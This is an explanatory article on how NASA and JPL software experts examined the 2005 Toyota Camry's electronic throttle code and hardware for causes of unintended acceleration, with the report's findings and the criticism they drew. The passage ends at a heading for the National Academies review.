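# JPL's software experts and the NASA study of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars

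## Early 2010: the complaints, the throttle system and the NASA team

Unintended acceleration is any acceleration that the driver did not intend, whatever the cause. A floor mat can trap the accelerator pedal, or the driver can press the wrong pedal. In cars where a computer and a motor work the throttle instead of a cable, faulty electronics or software might also cause it. In March 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked the NASA Engineering and Safety Center whether such faults were causing unintended acceleration in Toyota cars.

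The Center's team included two software specialists from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in Pasadena, California, that runs many of the agency's planetary missions. The team examined the engine software of the 2005 Toyota Camry and found no defect that would explain the severe complaints, but said this did not prove there was none. At a trial in 2013, experts who had also read Toyota's code blamed the code for a fatal crash.

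### The recalls and the request

Toyota's known problems were mechanical. On August 28, 2009, a Lexus ES350 crashed and caught fire near San Diego, killing four people. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that the fire melted the accelerator pedal onto an unsecured floor mat, which was meant for a different Lexus model and was too long for this one. Three days earlier, another customer of the same dealership had driven the car and complained that the mat trapped the pedal at high speed.

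In October 2009 Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to reshape or replace their pedals. In January 2010 it added 1.1 million. That same month it recalled 2.3 million vehicles, many of them included in the other recall, because friction inside the pedal assembly could make the pedal stick or return slowly. Congressional committees held seven hearings over the next four months. Some witnesses blamed an electronic defect or electromagnetic interference. David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, described experiments in which he produced unintended acceleration by introducing faults into Toyota vehicles. Others asked whether NHTSA had anyone who could find an electronic defect.

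Since 2000, NHTSA had opened eight investigations into unintended acceleration in Toyota products, seven of them involving cars with electronic throttles. Two ended in recalls, one for a floor mat and one for a loose trim panel. The agency closed a 2004 investigation of the throttle electronics without action and then denied four petitions to look again. So NHTSA brought in NASA partly to answer the complaint about expertise. It also asked the National Academy of Sciences for a slower, broader study of electronic controls across the whole industry.

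According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), NHTSA asked the NASA team to determine whether weaknesses in the design or implementation of Toyota's electronic throttle control could cause unintended acceleration, and whether those weaknesses could realistically show up in consumers' use of the cars. The second question matters because, to force a recall, NHTSA must prove that a substantial number of failures has occurred or is likely to occur on the road. Producing a fault on a workbench does not meet that test. The team did not evaluate the standards and processes for managing hazards during design.

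### What the complaints could show

Any vehicle owner can file a complaint with NHTSA. Between January 1, 2000 and March 5, 2010, the agency received 426,911 complaints about all makes and all kinds of problems. Its staff used a keyword search to find 19,269 candidates, then read each one. NASA gave the number of unintended-acceleration reports for model years 1998 to 2010 as 9,698 (NHTSA's figure is 9,701). Of these, 3,054 involved Toyota vehicles, including 831 about Camrys with electronic throttles.

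Nearly a third of the reports were about Toyota, but their timing makes that share weaker evidence against the company. NHTSA found that 71% of the Toyota complaints arrived after the floor-mat recall of October 2009, and 43% in February and March 2010 alone, during the hearings. Over the whole decade, owners filed 64% of complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010 the figure for unintended acceleration fell to 42%, and a quarter of the reports described incidents more than a year old. Complaints about other makes also rose.

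For this reason, NASA warned against treating the complaint totals as a failure rate. It suggested that publicity increases complaints because some drivers learn from the news that they can complain, others reconsider an event they had dismissed as trivial, and a few may hope for money. The team thought drivers were unlikely to have invented events, and worried more about the unknown number that nobody reports.

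The team also checked whether complaints rose when Toyota switched each model from a cable to an electronic throttle. Some models showed a small increase, some a slight decline and some no change. This is weak evidence that the electronics were not at fault, because news coverage affects complaint counts too much for them to settle the question either way.

The complaints were more useful as descriptions of symptoms. At least three reviewers read each of the 831 Camry reports. Typically, the acceleration came without warning, lasted seconds to minutes, left no physical trace and never happened again. About 540 reports described hard acceleration that the brakes did not clearly control, and the team worked out how far the throttle would have to open to produce that. Engine vacuum assists the brakes, but a driver who pumps the pedal with the throttle wide open uses up that assist. NHTSA tested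 a six-cylinder 2005 Camry with the assist used up. With 112 pounds of force on the brake pedal, the car could still slow at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity as long as the throttle was less than 24 to 30 degrees above idle, depending on the load. The team set its threshold for a large throttle opening at 25 degrees above idle. Any cause of the severe complaints had to open the throttle at least that far and leave no record of a fault.

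### From the pedal to the throttle valve

Toyota introduced its electronic throttle control, the ETCS-i, on the Camry in the 2002 model year. The throttle valve is a flap that regulates how much air enters the engine. Extra fuel or a differently timed spark adds little power without extra air, so a search for the cause of unintended acceleration has to concentrate on the valve.

Two sensors on the accelerator pedal turn its position into voltages. In the 2005 Camry these are potentiometers, resistors with a sliding contact. With the pedal at rest, one nominally gives 0.8 volts and the other 1.6, and both voltages rise as the driver presses down. The first controls the throttle and the second is a check on the first. Because the two voltages always differ by the same amount, many wiring faults produce a pair of readings that no pedal position could give.

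Both voltages go first to the monitor processor, the second of two chips in the engine computer, which converts them to numbers and sends them to the main processor every 8 milliseconds. NASA noted that this link has no data checks and no way to resend data. The main processor subtracts the pedal's rest position, which it updates from time to time as the sensors drift, and treats the difference as the driver's demand. It takes the larger of that demand and any request from cruise control, then adds what the engine needs to keep idling to get a target angle for the valve.

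Only the pedal function can open the throttle valve fully and keep it open. Idle control can open it no further than 15 degrees, and gear shifting no further than 5. Cruise control can open it only enough for a gentle acceleration of 0.06 g. In the 2005 car, stability control can only close it.

To move the valve to the target angle, the main processor sends pulses to the motor drive circuit, a set of transistor switches that controls the direction and strength of the current through the throttle motor. The motor turns the valve against springs. Two more sensors measure the valve's position, and the main processor keeps correcting it until it matches the target. If the motor loses power, the springs return the valve to 6.5 degrees from fully closed, a little more open than at idle.

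All this happens on a chip that also runs fuel injection, ignition and much else. The software divides the work into tasks, which are separately scheduled programs that take turns on the main processor. Each task has a fixed priority, and a higher-priority task can interrupt a lower-priority one. Tasks exchange information through shared memory, often in global variables, which every part of the program can read and change. For example, one task might store the pedal angle and another might read it.

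This is efficient but somewhat risky. If one task is interrupted halfway through an update, another may read a mixture of old and new data. A programming error in one task can also overwrite a value that belongs to another. Most such damage would be short-lived, because the software refreshes most sensor and control values at least every 16 milliseconds. An error would have to persist, or keep recurring, to hold a throttle open for several seconds.

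### The defences

Shutting off the engine at the first sign of trouble prevents a runaway car but may strand the driver in traffic. Toyota's engineers therefore gave the system five fail-safe modes of increasing severity. In most cases the system also stores a diagnostic trouble code, a fault record that a mechanic can read later.

| What the system detects | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| One pedal sensor has failed | Limp-home mode: the other sensor works the throttle, up to about 18 degrees, and pressing the brake returns it to idle |
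| Both pedal sensors have failed | Keeps the throttle at idle |
| The throttle sensors or motor have failed | Cuts power to the motor, so that the springs hold the valve at 6.5 degrees, and manages engine speed through fuel and ignition |
| The pedal reads as released but the engine exceeds 2,500 rpm | Cuts the fuel, and restores it at 1,100 rpm |
| A processor has failed, or the valve is stuck with too much air flowing | Turns the engine off |

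The fuel cut is the broadest of these protections. It needs only one of the two pedal sensors to read as released, and it works even if the throttle valve has jammed open. However, cruise control disables it, and it doesn't help when a fault makes the pedal look pressed. It also depends on the main processor, which both runs the fuel-cut software and commands the valve.

The monitor processor and the watchdogs protect against faults in that computer. The monitor processor can cut the throttle motor's power if it detects a fault in the main processor. It checks for signs of trouble in the shared data and in the motor's behaviour, but does not repeat the main processor's calculations and compare answers.

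A watchdog is a timer that resets a processor when its software stops sending regular signals. NASA wrote that the software restarts this timer from its lowest-priority task, which is the first to miss its turn when a processor is overloaded or frozen. A reset cuts the motor's power. This kind of timer is good at detecting a processor that has frozen entirely, but it may not detect that a single higher-priority task has stopped while the others keep running.

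To guard against memory errors, the software kept a second, inverted copy of some values and used a default if the two were inconsistent. According to NASA, the hardware could also correct a single bit flip (an accidental change to one stored binary digit) and detect a double one.

The team looked for faults that could cause a large throttle opening without being caught by any of these layers, and identified two possibilities. In the first, both pedal signals could fail together in a way that imitated a real foot on the pedal. In the second, the main processor could open the throttle on its own while still running fuel and ignition correctly, restarting its watchdog and exchanging normal data with the monitor processor. Electrical engineers could test the first possibility on a car, but investigating the second required reading the code.

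### Choosing a car and a team

No one found a Toyota that would repeatedly reproduce a large throttle opening on its own. If someone had, the team could have taken the car apart and looked for a manufacturing fault. Instead, because the complaints covered cars with different pedals, throttles and engine computers, the team studied the design. A design flaw should be present to some degree in every car built to that design.

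The 2005 Camry was a sensible place to start because it shares parts with the generations before and after it. The first electronic Camrys used potentiometers at both pedal and throttle. The 2005 model used a potentiometer at the pedal and magnetic (Hall effect) sensors at the throttle, and Camrys from 2007 on used magnetic sensors at both. The software specialists worked on the four-cylinder version. NHTSA also supplied six cars from owners who had complained. They had four- and six-cylinder engines and covered all three generations of hardware, but none was a 2005.

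Michael Kirsch of NASA's Langley Research Center and Oscar Gonzalez of Goddard Space Flight Center led the team. NASA listed 33 technical members, among them electronics engineers, specialists in interference and failed components, and a research psychologist. Two members, Gerard Holzmann and Ed Gamble, came from JPL. The others working on software were Michael Aguilar of Goddard, Michael Lowry, Johann Schumann and others at Ames Research Center, and Doron Drusinsky of the contractor Time Rover. Neither Holzmann nor Gamble is among the significant contributors on the signature page, and calling the work a JPL study overstates the laboratory's role.

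Holzmann was nonetheless an obvious person to ask. He had spent 23 years at Bell Labs, where he developed Spin, a model checker. When a tester runs a program with several tasks, their steps interleave in one particular order, and a bug may appear only in a different order that comes up once in a million runs. A model checker checks every possible execution of a model of the program and, if a stated property fails, produces the sequence of steps that led to the failure. Spin won a software award from the Association for Computing Machinery, and JPL's engineers were already using it when, as SpaceNews announced, Holzmann joined them to develop the new Laboratory for Reliable Software.

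That was in 2003. In September 2009, a few months before the Toyota request, Holzmann told NASA Tech Briefs that he had found every JPL mission writing its own coding standard. He said each standard had hundreds of rules that no developer seemed to read and that mostly could not be checked by machine. He went through the software failures of past missions and in 2006 published a short replacement, "The Power of 10", with ten rules for safety-critical code. One requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its repetitions. JPL later built its official standard around the ten rules.

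Holzmann did not expect rules or tools to make software perfect. "Reliability is a system property," he said in the same interview, and he wanted spacecraft software in which one module could fail and restart while the others carried on safely. By that standard, if the team found a bug in the Camry's code, it would also have to show that the bug could open the throttle and get past the monitor processor, the watchdog and the fuel cut.

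## April to August 2010: how the software team examined the Camry's code

From mid April to mid August 2010, software specialists from JPL and Ames travelled to Torrance, near Los Angeles, to read Toyota's code in a Toyota building. From June they also read it at a law firm's offices in San Jose. According to the software appendix of NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, Toyota controlled both sites and supplied the computers, and the team agreed to leave all source code and design documents there. NASA encrypted its own tools and intermediate results because they were on Toyota's machines.

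The program was in C, a common programming language, but its comments were in Japanese, so Toyota provided translation software and an interpreter. The two sides met several times a day, and at about six each evening Toyota's engineers sent the team's new questions to colleagues in Japan, who worked on them overnight. The team raised more than 100 such questions. Toyota also flew in specialists on the throttle, cruise control, brakes and transmission, most of them for a week or two. In *Ruling Out Bad Behavior*, an interview with the Caltech magazine *ENGenious*, Holzmann recalled "unlimited access" to the code and to experts who could explain it. Several of the team's results rest partly on what those experts said.

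Toyota's engineers wrote the software's specification. Denso, a supplier, wrote the code and tested its individual units, and Toyota then tested the complete program on a hardware test bench. Neither company tested whole subsystems, such as cruise control, in between. Toyota told the team that it had not tested the 2005 software against a full simulation of the car, so NASA had no existing simulation to use.

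The code had 296,211 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. The team looked for four kinds of cause: coding errors, flaws in the control logic, tasks that interfere with one another, and gaps in the fault protection.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools check a program's code for defects without running it. Toyota already used one such tool, QAC, and Exponent, a firm Toyota had hired, had used another, Polyspace. The team chose different ones because, in its experience, the warnings from different tools hardly overlap. It used the commercial analysers Coverity and CodeSonar, the Bell Labs research tool Uno, and the gcc compiler with all its warnings switched on.

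Coverity issued 418 warnings, or 1.41 per thousand lines of code (0.74 if comments and blank lines are counted). NASA wrote that a rate near or below one generally indicates a well-managed development process, and the Camry's rate is above or below one depending on which count is used. The published rate for the source code of gcc was 0.219, probably with comments and blank lines included. These rates don't bear directly on unintended acceleration, because one serious defect matters more than hundreds of trivial ones.

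CodeSonar does a deeper analysis and issues more warnings. NASA's text gives the total as 2,272, but in its table that number is for a single category, global variables that different files declare with different types, and all the categories add up to 4,220. Of these warnings, 962 were for possible buffer overruns, in which a program runs past the end of the memory reserved for some data. The team reviewed the warnings against the code and found nothing that would lead to unintended acceleration. NASA did not report how many warnings were real defects. At least one of Uno's warnings was for a real defect, in which the code put 17 bytes of data into a space for 16, but the team confirmed that the extra byte did no harm.

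The team also checked the code against MISRA, a set of coding guidelines for automotive software that Toyota had not adopted. Toyota's engineers said that their own rules were older than MISRA's first edition, from 1998, and that the code followed an estimated half of the MISRA rules. The team tested 35 rules and found 7,134 deviations from 14 of them. All but 31 of these deviations concerned macros, shorthand that the compiler expands before it translates the program.

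The team learned more by checking the code against the "Power of 10" rules, which Holzmann had published in 2006. More than 8,000 warnings concerned variables that were visible to more of the program than necessary. Two hundred functions were longer than 75 lines, and the longest had 740. The tool could not confirm that 59 loops would end. Toyota's programmers had also broken some of the company's own rules. For example, of 343 statements that choose between several cases, at least 105 had no default for an unexpected value. Such deviations make bugs easier to introduce and harder to find, though they are not bugs themselves.

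### Shared variables

Unnecessarily visible variables are most dangerous when several tasks share the same memory. NASA counted 9,273 global variables, 82% of the program's data objects, though the appendix gives 11,528 elsewhere. In more cautious designs, each task has its own memory and shares only a little of it.

Toyota's rules required a lower-priority task to mask interrupts (switch them off) while updating a variable that a higher-priority task could also change. Without masking, the lower-priority task might read a value of 10, to add one to it, and then be interrupted by the higher-priority task, which changes the value to 50. When the first task resumes, it writes 11, and the other task's update is lost. The team found 865 uses of masking, but it also found tasks of different priorities updating the same variable without it, apparently against the rule.

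Many global variables need no protection, because only one task uses them or because an old value does no damage, so the unmasked updates may have been harmless. But someone has to check each case. NASA estimated that a thorough manual check would take 17 to 34 weeks, and the whole study lasted about 17. The names also made the variables harder to trace. One name referred to 57 different objects in different parts of the program, and one object had 1,002 names.

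Toyota said its engineers had done the manual check and kept an annotated list of the results. The NASA team inspected a small random sample and found no discrepancies, but for most of the shared variables, the evidence against interference came from Toyota's own check.

### Model checking with Spin

The team used Spin, a model checker, to check the routines for masking interrupts. Unlike static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns, a model checker can prove that something never happens, at least in a model.

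The difficulty is nesting. One function masks interrupts and then calls another, which masks them too. If the inner function simply switched interrupts back on when it finished, the outer function would lose its protection halfway through. Toyota's routine therefore saves the processor's status before switching interrupts off. The matching routine switches them on again only if the saved status shows that they were on before. The model tests this with two identical tasks:

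1. A task can take a step only if interrupts are on, or if it was the one that switched them off.
2. Each task masks interrupts twice, one mask inside the other, and then adds one to a shared counter.
3. The task checks that the counter is exactly one. A two would mean that both tasks had entered the protected code together.
4. It subtracts one, leaves the inner region and checks that interrupts are still off.
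5. It leaves the outer region. When both tasks have finished, the counter must be zero and interrupts must be on.

In a fraction of a second, Spin checked every order in which the two tasks could take these steps and found no violation. This proves that the routines work when programmers use them, but it doesn't cover the updates that programmers left unmasked.

Ideally the team would have modelled the whole throttle system and used Spin to check whether the throttle could ever open wide without a fully pressed pedal. The system's size was one obstacle, because the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of processes, as Holzmann (1997) explained in *The Model Checker SPIN*. The team also lacked a simulation to supply realistic values for everything the software reads from the car. It instead chose modules close to the system's inputs and outputs, because a bad input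 could be mistaken for a real pedal signal and an error in the last steps before the motor might escape the monitoring software.

| Model | Question | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interrupt masking | Can two tasks enter protected code at the same time? | Verified |
| Motor drive circuit | Can it hold the throttle wide open when its inputs do not demand that? | Verified |
| Switch inputs | Can the software hold on to a wrong reading of the gear-position or brake-light switch? | Verified |
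| Sensor inputs | Can the software confuse 10-bit and 12-bit readings? | Potential issue |
| Motor pulses | Can the software send the motor circuit an invalid combination of signals? | Potential issue |
| Pedal learning | Can the software register a pressed pedal after the driver has released it? | Inconclusive |

The sensor readings could get mixed up only if a task ran so late that it overlapped the next cycle. Toyota's engineers replied that the necessary delays were unrealistically long and that a mix-up would do no harm.

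The software controls the throttle motor's strength by varying how long the transistors stay on in each 2-millisecond cycle. Using Spin, the team found that if one calculation ran late while the motor was reversing direction, the software could switch on two transistors that together cause a short circuit. Toyota at first did not consider such a delay credible, but its engineers then took measurements, found delays, and calculated a worst case. The published appendix omits the figures, and Holzmann told ENGenious that much of the analysis had not been made public.

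The team judged the problem harmless because the motor drive circuit blocks the short-circuiting combination, whatever the software commands. It also verified that this code, the last step before the motor, holds the throttle wide open only in response to a request for full power. The code would still carry out such a request if an earlier calculation had made it in error.

### Why pedal learning stayed open

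An error in the pedal's rest position could look like a foot on the pedal. The software relearns that position only when the car has reached 15 km/h and then slowed to 3 km/h or less, the brake light is on, and the pedal reading has been steady for two seconds. Each update can move the learned position by at most about half a degree. If the reading has shifted by more than 0.0388 volts, the software stops learning until the car comes to a halt. If the shift is more than 0.2 volts, it stops learning until the driver turns off the ignition.

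These limits, which keep the software from learning a false position, can also keep it from learning the true one. The team worked through an example in which the sensor reading shifted by 0.2 volts. With learning suspended, the software could treat a released pedal as pressed by 5 degrees, or 13% of its travel. A driver would notice the effect, but the car would keep no record that learning had stopped. Toyota said that even a broken sensor spring would shift the reading by less than 0.152 volts.

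The team built three models. It based the first on Toyota's summary of the algorithm and the second on a model that colleagues at Ames had made in Simulink, an engineering simulation program. Both depended on someone's interpretation of the code, and Holzmann and Joshi (2004) had warned in *Model-Driven Software Verification* that whoever builds a model by hand needs to know the application well. The third model ran Toyota's actual code under Spin's control. But that code responds to about 35 changing inputs, and the team had only a rough approximation of how they behave in a moving car; an accurate one could have taken months to build.

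Spin found cases in which the computed pedal position was not zero even though the driver had released the pedal. This was to be expected, given the limits on learning. But the inputs were too rough for the team to tell which cases were possible in a real car, so it recorded the result as inconclusive and used the issue to design vehicle tests.

### Simulated drives

The team also used Simulink to model the control logic as a whole. The largest model, which combined the pedal and cruise control, had 1,038 functional blocks. To see whether a brief electrical disturbance could leave the throttle open, the team gave both pedal sensors false voltages for two successive steps of 10 milliseconds, then returned them to normal. It ran 114,244 combinations, which took 32 processors 13 hours. None left the throttle open by more than 20 degrees without triggering a fault code, and the largest increase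 was about 17.2 degrees.

The team used another 16,384 runs to test whether cruise control could switch itself on, and 24,576 to test whether it could fail to cancel. They found no failures, though the runs did not cover every condition for cancelling. For idle control the team ran 258,048 cases and found a maximum opening of 11.6 degrees, when the coolant sensor gave its coldest readings. The idle software does not cross-check that sensor, so the team added a failed coolant sensor to its vehicle tests.

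The Simulink models could expose design flaws but were much less likely to expose programming errors, because the team had built them mainly from Toyota's specifications and not from the code. The team tried to insert the real code into the models but ran out of time. In July it began building the main processor's entire program to run on a computer, and it used this version to confirm which sensor voltages trigger fault codes. The results matched those of the Simulink models point by point. However, this version ran tasks on a fixed schedule instead of under the car's operating system, so it was unsuitable for finding interference between tasks.

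The team tested an error on real cars only if there was some way to create it and it would persist and affect the throttle without triggering a fault code. NASA tested failures of external sensors and controls extensively but could not demonstrate corruption of data inside the software. The vehicle tests therefore covered bad inputs much better than malfunctions in the computer itself.

### Timing

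Even correct code can run too late if the main processor has more work than it can finish. Important tasks would then miss their scheduled times, and the computer might reset. Toyota's tests showed that the processor was idle less than 20% of the time at 5,000 rpm and above. The company had also measured the spare time of a task that runs every 4 milliseconds, but only for ten seconds, whereas NASA estimated that Camrys of this kind drove about a billion hours a year.

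At the team's request, Toyota ran the engine computer on its test bench for an hour at each of three engine speeds and recorded the task's spare time in every cycle. The team estimated that the task itself takes 121 microseconds. Subtracting this and the spare time from 4 milliseconds gives the time the task spent waiting. At 6,000 rpm, the highest normal engine speed, the team had 880,571 distinct samples, and most waits were shorter than 800 microseconds.

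The waiting times formed several peaks that no simple curve fitted, so the team fitted a bell curve only to the waits above 800 microseconds. Its mean was 982.6 microseconds and its standard deviation 45.1 (the appendix calls this figure the variance but uses it as a standard deviation). A wait of 4 milliseconds would then lie

(4,000 − 982.6) / 45.1 ≈ 67

standard deviations above the mean. By NASA's formula the probability is about 1 in 10 to the power 975. At 8,000 rpm, which the engine can reach only under laboratory conditions, the distance was still about 40 standard deviations.

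A probability that small depends almost entirely on the assumption that the bell curve continues far beyond the data. The measurements are good evidence that ordinary load would not delay this task for 4 milliseconds. They can't rule out a rare event of a different kind, such as a programming error that was never triggered during those hours of bench testing.

The team therefore also used aiT, a tool that calculates an upper limit on a function's running time from the compiled code. The tool had no exact model of Toyota's custom processor, so the team substituted a similar one and allowed for an error of 20%. The team also had to guide the tool by hand through every function it tried. Each function that aiT could analyse needed less than a tenth of the time available. But aiT analyses one task at a time, so these results don't rule out that several functions together could take too long.

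### Recursion and the stack

aiT could not analyse one function because it was recursive, meaning that it called itself through other functions. Recursion also made Toyota's calculation of the program's stack size unreliable. The stack is the memory that holds the working data of functions in progress. Each call takes up space on the stack until the function returns. If the stack outgrows the space set aside for it, it can overwrite neighbouring data.

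A tool can easily compute the worst case for a program without recursion by finding the chain of calls that needs the most memory and adding it up. Recursion lets the chain loop back on itself, and the tool can't determine how many times. Toyota had used a tool called gstack, which gave a maximum of 1,688 bytes. Experts at the 2013 trial would dispute that figure. According to its manual, gstack does not work on recursive programs. To be safe, Toyota had reserved 4,096 bytes, more than twice the computed maximum.

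Toyota's engineers said they had used recursion deliberately, to reuse existing code without changing or retesting it. They had reviewed the recursion by hand and were confident that it could happen no more than once on any path through the program. The NASA team traced one of the three places where recursion occurred and found two recursive calls, one inside the other, which Toyota confirmed. That path did terminate. The team did not analyse the other two places.

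Toyota also argued that no stack overflow had occurred in testing, because the watchdog had never reset the processor. It reasoned that an overflow would probably corrupt memory, and that the resulting misbehaviour would trigger a reset. The weakness in this argument is that the watchdog could miss an overflow. The processor had no memory protection to detect one directly, and the software could still restart its watchdog on time even with corrupted data.

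### What the team left unfinished

NASA said a full timing analysis would still require an accurate model of the processor, analysis of more functions, and a calculation of the worst delays tasks could cause one another. Toyota would have to remove the recursion before any tool could do the analysis automatically. The team had also not finished verifying how the software learns the engine's idle setting, and it had barely begun to test the complete program.

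The team also had not established how the car behaves during a reset. NASA expected most timing or recursion failures to end in a reset, which cuts power to the throttle motor, so this behavior was an important part of the case that such failures were safe. The main processor restarts in about 94 milliseconds and the monitor processor in 134, too fast for a driver to notice, and the car keeps no record of the reset. The team had data from only one test, run by Toyota, and proposed more tests to show that the controls remain safe through one or several resets.

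## 2011–2012: what the report concluded and how it was received

NASA's report, dated January 18, 2011, contains ten findings (F-1 to F-10), eleven observations and one recommendation. The team did not think the electronics were a likely cause of the severe complaints, but it identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle more than 25 degrees above idle without storing a trouble code: a pair of faults in the pedal sensors, or a malfunction in the main processor that the monitor processor fails to detect. NASA recorded no dissent within the team.

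### Two faults in the pedal circuit

The team could produce the pedal scenario on purpose. By adding particular resistances to the pedal circuit, it could make the computer read a released pedal as a pressed one, in principle up to full throttle. David Gilbert had told Congress something similar in 2010. The harder question was whether two such faults would ever occur by accident, because four conditions have to hold:

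1. The faults must have the right resistance. About 7% of the possible pairs of sensor voltages look like a pedal pressed far enough for a large opening, while about 86% trigger a trouble code.
2. They must affect the right wires. The circuit has six lines, any of which can break, and 15 pairs of lines that can touch, which makes 21 possible single faults. In most versions of the scenario only two of the 21 will do, and this has to happen twice.
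3. The timing must be right. Either both faults occur within half a second of each other or, in cars with magnetic pedal sensors, an undetected first fault is already within a narrow range of resistance when the second occurs.
4. The driver must let the pedal return to rest within half a second, because in most versions pressing it can expose the fault.

If this were happening on the road, many more pedals should have failed slightly differently and stored a code. If all 21 faults were equally likely, two random faults would both affect the right wires about once in 110 times, since (2/21)² ≈ 0.009, even ignoring resistance and timing. Mechanics should therefore have seen at least a hundred coded failures for each silent one. But the warranty records contained 348 relevant trouble codes, compared with about 540 severe Camry complaints.

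This is good evidence that paired pedal faults did not cause most of the complaints, though it can't rule out a few. Warranty records usually cover only a car's first three years. The calculation also assumes that the two faults are independent, but a single cause, such as contamination, might produce both. However, NASA expected contamination and corrosion to produce a wide range of resistances, and therefore many trouble codes. The team also measured the six complaint cars and found none of the necessary electrical paths.

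### The tin whisker

One owner who had complained to NHTSA still had her faulty pedal, from a 2002 model. The team found a 248-ohm short circuit between its two sensor outputs, which should be isolated. The cause was a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow spontaneously from tin-plated metal. This one was 1.9 millimetres long and less than two thousandths of a millimetre thick. A second long whisker was growing from a neighbouring 5-volt terminal but had not touched anything. The team also found whiskers in two other pedals of the potentiometer type.

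The team then created the same short in a 2005 Camry. The result depended on when the short appeared:

| Situation | Trouble code | Response to the pedal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The short appears while driving | Stored, with a warning light | Limp-home mode |
| The driver later restarts the car | Code and light remain | Depends on how fast the driver presses |
| A mechanic clears the code, or someone disconnects the battery | Does not return | Depends on how fast the driver presses |
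| The short appears while the car is off, and the driver starts it with the pedal partly pressed | None | Depends on how fast the driver presses |

If the driver pressed the accelerator quickly, the car stayed in limp-home mode. If the driver took more than half a second to press the first half inch, the throttle hesitated and then jumped by up to about 15 degrees. The throttle could open fully if the driver kept pressing, and pressing the brake pedal no longer closed it. Releasing the accelerator always closed the throttle, and the brakes still worked.

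The whisker therefore did not cause a runaway car by itself, but this fault from a customer's car had defeated one of Toyota's main protections, in some cases without setting a trouble code. NASA acknowledged that a car with this short might also be vulnerable to a specific second fault that could, in theory, cause unintended acceleration. NHTSA checked data from 188 Toyota complaint vehicles and found no proof that this was happening. Whiskers are also a poor explanation for complaints about Camrys from 2007 on, because one of the two makes of magnetic pedal in those cars is protected against such shorts and the other keeps the two signals physically apart.

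### Interference

Electromagnetic interference was a popular theory because it can disturb a circuit without leaving physical evidence. The team ran the six complaint cars on rollers and exposed them to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some cars stored trouble codes, slowed down or stalled, but none opened its throttle.

Finding F-9 reports this result, but only for radiated interference. The team also fed interference directly into the wiring, and one of these tests opened the throttle. The testers had separated the two pedal signal wires from their bundle and injected a strong audio-frequency signal into both. The engine sped up, and the car stored no code. NASA said the signal was far stronger than any source in a car would produce and could not reach the wires this way in normal use. That is a reasonable argument for discounting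 the result, but the executive summary goes too far in stating that interference testing produced no unintended acceleration. The team did not study aftermarket equipment, such as remote starters.

### What finding F-10 covers

The team found no path through the code that would make the main processor open the throttle undetected, and no single stored value that would do so if corrupted. The team was confident partly because of the computer's memory protection, but experts at the 2013 trial disputed the report's description of that protection.

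In finding F-10, on the code of the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, NASA reported that, with the tools the team used, "software defects that unilaterally cause a UA [unintended acceleration] were not found". NASA did not define "unilaterally", but elsewhere in the report the word describes software that opens the throttle on its own. Read literally, the finding does not cover a bug that is dangerous only in combination with a hardware fault. The finding also lists recursion and worst-case timing among the things the team analysed, although it had finished neither analysis. Elsewhere in the report, NASA put faults related to timing margins outside the scope of the study.

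The team counted a result as a finding only if it rested on engineering analysis, vehicle tests, and evidence from the field, such as complaints, warranty data or recovered parts. A relevant result without physical evidence could only be an observation. The whisker easily met the standard for a finding because the team could put it under a microscope, but a software fault might disappear when the driver switched off the engine. The team noted in Observation O-7 that no method existed for capturing what the software was doing before an event, and the 2005 Camry's crash recorder stored no data from before a crash.

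A software error could have caused some of the complaints without leaving evidence that would qualify as a finding. To report a software cause, the team would probably have had to find the error in the code and then reproduce it in a car. This standard suited NHTSA, which has to prove real failures to force a recall. But it makes the lack of a software finding weaker evidence against a defect than the lack of a hardware finding.

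NASA wrote that no reasonable amount of testing can prove that a modern car's electronics and software are free of errors, and that the absence of proof against Toyota's throttle control "does not vindicate the system".

The other findings were mostly reassuring. Toyota had designed in protection against single failures and some double failures (F-2), and the team found no electrical failure that affected the brakes (F-3). Faults in cruise control could cause only gentle acceleration (F-7). Faults in idle control, gear shifting, stability control or the throttle itself could open the throttle by less than 5 degrees, and 8.5 pounds of force on the brake pedal would then hold a stopped car (F-8).

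NASA's only recommendation was that NHTSA consider further study, regulation or policy, looking in particular at how the railway, aerospace, military and medical sectors manage safety-critical functions. The team had not evaluated Toyota's process for managing hazards, so it could not say how the company compared with them.

### LaHood's announcement

Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood presented the results on February 8, 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said, according to a press release since republished by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). In the same release, Michael Kirsch, one of the team's leaders, said only that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic malfunction causing large unintended accelerations. LaHood treated NASA's failure to find a cause as showing that none existed, an inference NASA warned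 against in its report.

### The critics

Safety Research & Strategies, a Massachusetts consultancy, published a long critique that May. Its clients included lawyers suing Toyota, so it was not a neutral party. Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011), in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, agreed that unintended acceleration was rare and had several causes. But they pointed out that a fault that is unlikely in any one car can still affect thousands in a fleet of millions.

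Kane and colleagues complained mainly that nobody outside could check the work. Reporters had not seen the reports before the press conference, and NHTSA released supporting documents months later with many passages blacked out. NHTSA said the redactions protected business secrets, but Kane and colleagues replied that some protected no legitimate secret. Their clients' interests don't weaken their main complaint, because an outside engineer could not repeat the software analysis without the code or the missing figures.

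They also questioned the study's independence. The NHTSA officials who directed it had overseen earlier Toyota investigations, and the team, which they said had no specialist in engine management, relied on Toyota's engineers to explain the system. Exponent, the firm working for Toyota's lawyers, had analysed the warranty claims that NHTSA and NASA used to play down the tin whiskers. The argument from missing trouble codes also depends on the reliability of the warranty data.

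Other criticisms were weaker. Kane and colleagues wrote that NASA never carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method of listing what can fail and with what result. But NASA's report includes a table of this kind, and the National Academies later described it as such an analysis. The critics also reported that, even before the news coverage, owners of Camrys with electronic throttles complained significantly more often than owners of Camrys without them. NASA had found no consistent rise across Toyota's models. A higher rate for the Camry would be a reason to examine the switch to electronic throttles more closely, but it wouldn't show that the electronics had malfunctioned.

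### The National Academies review

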